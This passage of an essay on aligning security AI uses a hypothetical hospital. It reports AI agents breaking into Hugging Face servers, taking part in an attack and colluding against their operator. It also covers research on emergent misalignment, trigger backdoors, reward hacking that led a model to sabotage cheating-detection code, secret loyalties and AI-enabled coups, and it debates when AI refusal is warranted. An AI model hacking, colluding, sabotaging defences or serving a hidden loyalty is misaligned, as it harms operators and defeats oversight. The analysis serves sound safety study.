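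This reading is a bigger problem for step 4 than for step 3. Step 4 is the claim that only contested value judgments require value alignment. Almost everyone agrees that breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong, but developers may still have good reason to want an AI to hold that value itself, as a second safeguard.

The Hugging Face records give only modest support for relying on such a safeguard. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents they counted as already active on the message board joined the attack. The agents' scruples could also be selective. One agent stopped a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this manipulative, but the same agent had earlier found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract files from the company's servers.

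Some of the agents' values made things worse. Many helped their "peers" when this did nothing for their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks so that the group could learn something. One was reluctant to give up its remaining budget for an experiment but decided that fairness and its earlier promise required it. Fairness and promise-keeping are good values, but here they served a group of agents that was cheating its operator. An AI with values of its own therefore also has to recognise whose claims on it are legitimate.

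### Training on insecure code

Training an AI to do one job may also change its general character, so a developer may not be able to avoid these questions by training only for the job. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

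On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. The rate was considerably lower on a wider set of questions, so the 20% figure overstates how often the model gave misaligned answers in general.

Comparison models trained on secure code didn't show this effect, and neither did those trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it to teach a security class. Knowing how to write a flaw was therefore not the cause. The model seems to have learned something broader from examples in which an assistant quietly harmed the person it was helping. This is fairly good news for defensive work, because an AI has to know what insecure code looks like to repair it.

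Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. That version gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. A hospital that tested such a model without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models. The version of the original research published in Nature in January 2026 reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases with some models.

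*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found patterns of activity inside affected models that matched a "misaligned persona", roughly the character of a villain. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. The damage may therefore be easy to repair once someone notices it.

The closest parallel to patching comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that allowed such cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in situations where nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was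 acceptable in that setting greatly reduced the wider misalignment, even though the model went on cheating. As with the security class, the effect depended on what the behaviour meant in context.

The experiment links two items on the hospital's list. If a developer carelessly rewards patches that pass tests without fixing anything, the AI may learn to write such patches and also become more willing to sabotage defences. OpenAI saw elaborate cheating become more common during a training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model, and thinks that rewarding it may have encouraged the later behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not shown that the cheating caused the attack.

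These experiments undermine the idea that an AI's values can be ignored because its job is narrow, since training for the job may change those values. They don't show that teaching an AI to patch software makes it hostile, and most of them used training data that a careful developer would reject.

### Whether a narrow task is easier to align

Yudkowsky favoured limited tasks partly because they seemed easier to describe than everything people value. In a forum discussion of this approach, a critic replied that aligning an AI to a narrow task might be harder. The discussion's example was an AI that puts a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. The critic argued that what a given agent wants may have a fairly short mathematical definition, whereas the phrase "undesirable side effects" hides a lot of complexity.

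The order to repair the buffer has the same problem. The repair's undesirable side effects include lost blood results, long Hindi names being cut off, and others that nobody has thought of yet. An AI that understood only buffers would need a list of these effects, but if it understood what the hospital's staff and patients wanted, it could work them out for itself.

Defenders of limited tasks answer that learning what people want is also extremely hard. Developers can train an AI only on situations that people can judge, and people can be fooled about the rest. Some concede that a limited task may be harder in theory. They still prefer it for the first powerful systems, because developers may have only months or a few years to get those systems working, and an AI that gets a limited task slightly wrong would probably do less damage than one that gets human values slightly wrong.

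One defender suggested restricting what the AI thinks about, for example to a small cube of space. Another participant objected that intense activity inside the cube could still release dangerous heat outside it. Similarly, an AI that considers only one software library may break the programs that depend on it.

The 2026 incidents suggest that describing the task is no longer the main obstacle. OpenAI's agents understood their scope well enough to write down that they were leaving it, so a better definition of the task would have made little difference.

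A narrow task still has a practical advantage because people can more easily see when an AI goes outside it. An AI with the broad goal of protecting patients might have many good reasons to contact another company. But if the hospital's AI is told only to repair the buffer on a copy of the server, a single attempt to log in to the supplier's computers is enough reason to stop it and investigate.

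## Obedient security AI and the concentration of power

Suppose the hospital gets an AI with none of the faults behind the Hugging Face attack. It stays within its scope, reports honestly and does what the people in charge want. The hospital's owner tells it to search staff messages for anyone organising a union, and to record the search as an insider-threat check. The AI warns him that this is probably illegal. He insists, so it runs the search, and over the next few months the organisers lose their jobs for small mistakes that he overlooks in everyone else.

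By Christiano's definition this AI is aligned. Critics of obedient AI object to it in steps:

- Security protects whoever controls a system from everyone else.
- People who do security work can refuse an order, resign or leak it.
- An AI that only tries to do what its operator wants will do none of these things.
- Replacing the people with the AI therefore removes a check on whoever gives the orders.
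- So a minimally aligned AI strengthens its commander, who may be a hospital owner, the head of a company or a ruler.

The objection grants the intent alignment that step 5 of the original argument asks for, and denies that it suffices.

### Staff who can refuse

Even a routine security patch protects whoever controls the system. The patch that keeps strangers out of a hospital's patient records would also keep journalists out of a secret police force's list of informers. Much of the worry about AI misuse is about outsiders, such as terrorists and thieves. One forum participant argued that people with full authority to use the system are the bigger danger, because no security measure can stop them. This is slightly overstated, since requiring two officials to approve an order can stop one of them from acting alone, though it does little against someone who appoints both.

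Staff can sometimes stop such a person, or at least expose him. Snowden had worked as a system administrator for NSA contractors, a job that a security AI could largely take over. Two months after his disclosures began, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said the agency planned to cut its system administrators by about 90% and automate their work. He wanted to prevent leaks, an ordinary security aim, but the cut would also leave fewer people able to tell the public about a programme they thought unlawful.

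The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose an order needs n people, and each would refuse or leak it with probability q, independently of the others. As with the planted flaws, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If the owner needs eight analysts to read a year of messages, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or leaking, there is a 57% chance that at least one will. If he needs only the head of IT, who passes the order to an AI, the chance is 10%. A ruler who needs 1,000 people faces a 99% chance of at least one refusal or leak, even when each person's chance is only 0.5%. If he needs only five people, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

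Real people don't decide independently. Fear can silence a whole office, and one resignation rarely stops a government. Rulers also choose staff for loyalty, and it is easier to find five loyal people than a large staff of them.

Staff do not always disobey for good reasons. Some leak data for money, and others misuse their access, like a nurse who reads her neighbour's psychiatric notes. Even an honest owner therefore has good reasons to prefer an AI, so the check that human refusal provides could disappear without anyone intending to remove it.

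### Ruling with fewer people

Buterin makes the political version of this argument in *My techno-optimism*. Large empires used to leave their subjects some freedom because rulers couldn't watch everyone and the local officials they relied on diluted their orders. AI could remove both limits. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and fears that similar technology could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country. He credits the people needed to carry out orders with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the Berlin Wall to open and saving lives during the Holocaust.

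In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study how a small group might use AI to seize power. Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and they argue that AI could replace enough of these people that a small group would not need the rest. They identify three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

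Security work is exposed to all of these. A security AI can often read the logs, lock accounts and decide which devices may connect, so a leader whose orders it always obeys could cut off his opponents' communications in minutes. An AI with a secret loyalty might serve the hospital well in every test and still obey someone at the company that trained it, in which case it wouldn't be intent-aligned with the hospital. A group with exclusive access to the best model for finding flaws could break into its rivals' systems while keeping its own safe.

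Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers prohibit helping with coups in both their models' instructions and their government contracts. They also call for audits for secret loyalties and for governments to buy military AI from several suppliers. The contract proposal was severely tested the following year.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using a special version of Claude since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin gives the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits through the software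 or see what the department did with Claude.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said in a public statement that, for example, the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life.

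Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Both sides therefore claimed to oppose mass surveillance, but they disagreed about whether the law already banned everything that should count as mass surveillance, and about whether a supplier could add its own limits.

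On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws.

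Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused one of the two laws. She noted in her order that the department had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and that the department remained free to buy AI elsewhere.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the risk depended on what the company did, and that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

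There was some evidence for that fear, but not much. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, mentions that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin's order describes what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

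The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malice. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her distinction matters for security AI in general. A saboteur lets a commander believe the job is done, but an AI that says openly what it won't do gives him time to find another way. He may still regard any possible refusal as a defect, much like a flaw an enemy could exploit.

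Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed several panel rulings that favoured the government.

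At the start of December 2026 the request still appeared to be pending. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from one designation, but the other let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. On 20 November the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two limits in Lin's account.

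Cooperation on finding flaws continued despite the quarrel. Lin mentions news reports that the NSA and NASA began using Mythos in April, weeks after the president's ban, and in May Michael himself described the model as a separate matter because it could find and patch vulnerabilities. This gives some support to step 3 of the original argument, since people who fought bitterly over surveillance could still agree that software needs repairing. The support is weaker than it looks because a government may also want such a model for attacks.

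The dispute also shows that one supplier's refusal can have little effect. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move to other suppliers was nearly complete. An employee who refuses can also be replaced, but a government has more trouble replacing thousands of employees than replacing a single AI company.

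### What developers tell their models to refuse

Anthropic also tries to build limits into Claude's character. It trains its general models on Claude's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. To address the loss of human refusal, Anthropic asks Claude in the document to think of itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

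To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, whether it will remain subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person is acting openly. The owner's order does badly on all three. He is probably breaking the law, the staff can't contest a search they don't know about, and the false label exists to hide the search. A Claude model that followed its constitution would probably refuse the order.

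The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for them. One is helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Searching one hospital's messages is far less serious than that, so the refusal would depend on Claude's judgment.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The late 2025 version includes a commitment that nobody should use OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance. Otherwise, the models put OpenAI's rules above those of the business using the model, and the business's rules above those of the individual user. An AI built this way might refuse to help a government watch a whole city, but reading the messages of one employer's staff less clearly counts as mass surveillance.

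OpenAI has made similar promises about its military work. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that principles OpenAI published in July exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons from its contracts with the defence department. Amodei had dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. He runs a competitor, but his doubt is fair because an outsider can't easily check what a model does on a classified network.

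Both documents give an AI much less freedom to act than a human employee has. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment on this. OpenAI tells its models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. Either company's AI could refuse the owner's request, but it would not warn the nurses, so he could look for a more obedient AI without their ever knowing he had asked.

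### Leaving the limits to the law

Many people would rather have elected governments and courts set the limits than an AI or its maker. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military decisions. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Nobody elected Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a different chief executive might use the same power to block something most voters want.

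This reply works fairly well for the union order. American labour law generally forbids employers to spy on union organising, and European data-protection law specially protects information about union membership. The hospital's AI could refuse because the search is illegal, without having any opinion about unions. An AI that follows both the law and its operator has more than intent alignment, but far less than a complete set of good values.

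A court can act only when someone brings it evidence, and the owner has told the AI to falsify the record. In a hospital with human analysts, one of them might have supplied that evidence. An AI could partly replace this safeguard by refusing to write false log entries, provided that the log goes to a staff panel or a regulator and the owner can't edit it. The owner might never order the search if the log entry had to say "search for union organisers".

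Law is a much weaker check on a ruler who can change it. In a country that bans independent unions, a law-abiding AI would help find the organisers. Democracies' laws have gaps too. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) warns that a government's AI safety rules would by default exempt its own military and the companies working closely with it. Courts can also take a long time to settle a case. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, but her full ruling took more than five months. Another court soon reached a different result under a different law.

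### An AI that judges its orders

When the law fails, an AI could judge for itself whether an order is legitimate, but it might judge badly. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are a mild example. In a war or an emergency ward, a mistaken refusal could kill someone. The appeals court took the government's concern about this risk seriously.

People could also manipulate such an AI. The owner might tell it that the hospital's lawyers have approved the search because a group of organisers is stealing patient records. That could be true. A real thief who knew that the AI avoided union business might put "union meeting" at the top of every message about stolen records. The AI needs evidence to tell these cases apart, but the owner controls most of what it sees.

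He could also avoid asking the suspicious question by making a series of requests that each look like ordinary staff management. He might ask for a list of people who send many messages after their shifts, then a chart of who writes to whom, and finally the names of those who complained about pay. A commenter in the same forum discussion suggested that trained refusals would still hinder a company head planning a takeover, because he would need a version of the model without them, and the company could restrict access to it. The commenter conceded that refusals would be almost useless against familiar measures such as gradually increasing the surveillance of dissidents.

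An AI's mistakes also spread further than a person's. If 500 hospitals each have their own security analysts, some will refuse the order and some will obey. If all 500 use the same model, they will probably get similar answers, so a trick that works in one hospital may work in the rest. A false alarm could also stop a legitimate investigation in all of them.

These problems are a good reason to let an AI refuse, but a much weaker reason to let it act on its own. If it refuses by mistake, a person can usually still do the task or explain why it is justified. A mistake would be harder to undo if the AI had locked the owner out or sent his order to a newspaper. This difference shrinks as hospitals lose the staff who could do the work without the AI, and a refusal may eventually amount to the veto that Hegseth complained about.

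### A short list of refusals

Developers could avoid much of this judgment by adding a few fixed refusals to an otherwise obedient AI. It might refuse to help with a coup, falsify security logs, or search for people's political and union activity. This requires much less than full value alignment. People with very different politics could agree on most of these refusals, and testers could use thousands of sample orders to check that the AI follows them.

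The list would block the owner's original order, because he named the union. If he asked instead for "employees planning to disrupt hospital operations", the AI would have to recognise what he was looking for. To do that, it would need to understand workplaces and why people lie to security staff, but it would not need a personal commitment to trade unions. A list that mentioned only mass surveillance and coups would probably not cover the order. A longer list would cover more abuses but cause more disputes, for example over whether a strike in an emergency ward deserves the same protection as a meeting about pay.

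Someone also has to write the list of refusals. If the AI refuses because its developer told it to, it is still obedient, but to the developer, and the hospital's owner has lost power to the head of an AI company. That may be an improvement, because the company head gains nothing from breaking up a nurses' union. But Davidson and colleagues worry about company heads as well as rulers, and a developer could quietly remove a refusal that interfered with its plans. Publishing the list helps only if outsiders can also test whether the models follow it.

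### Defences that people run themselves

Buterin prefers to spread power rather than try to make its holders, or their AIs, behave well. In *d/acc*, he favours defensive tools that don't assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", and points out that central authorities are often the source of the danger. An encrypted messaging app on a nurse's own phone is such a tool. If the organisers use one, the hospital's AI will find nothing about the union when it searches the hospital's server.

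Obedience looks much better in this setting. A nurse's own security AI should do what she wants, even if the hospital's owner wants something else. A million obedient AIs that each protect a different person don't give any one person power over the others. For this kind of work, intent alignment may be nearly enough, as long as each AI also stays out of other people's systems.

The same protection helps a nurse who is selling patient records, and the hospital would have to catch her through its own access log. The owner still controls the workstations and the rotas, and he could require staff to install hospital software on their phones, perhaps in the name of security. His AI may be far more capable than anything a nurse can afford, and approved organisations can already use cyber models that individuals cannot. Decentralised defence would therefore work best if the developers of those models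 also offered strong, cheap protection to individuals. Staff would need it before the owner starts looking for organisers, because downloading a new messaging app on a hospital computer the week after a pay dispute may draw his attention.
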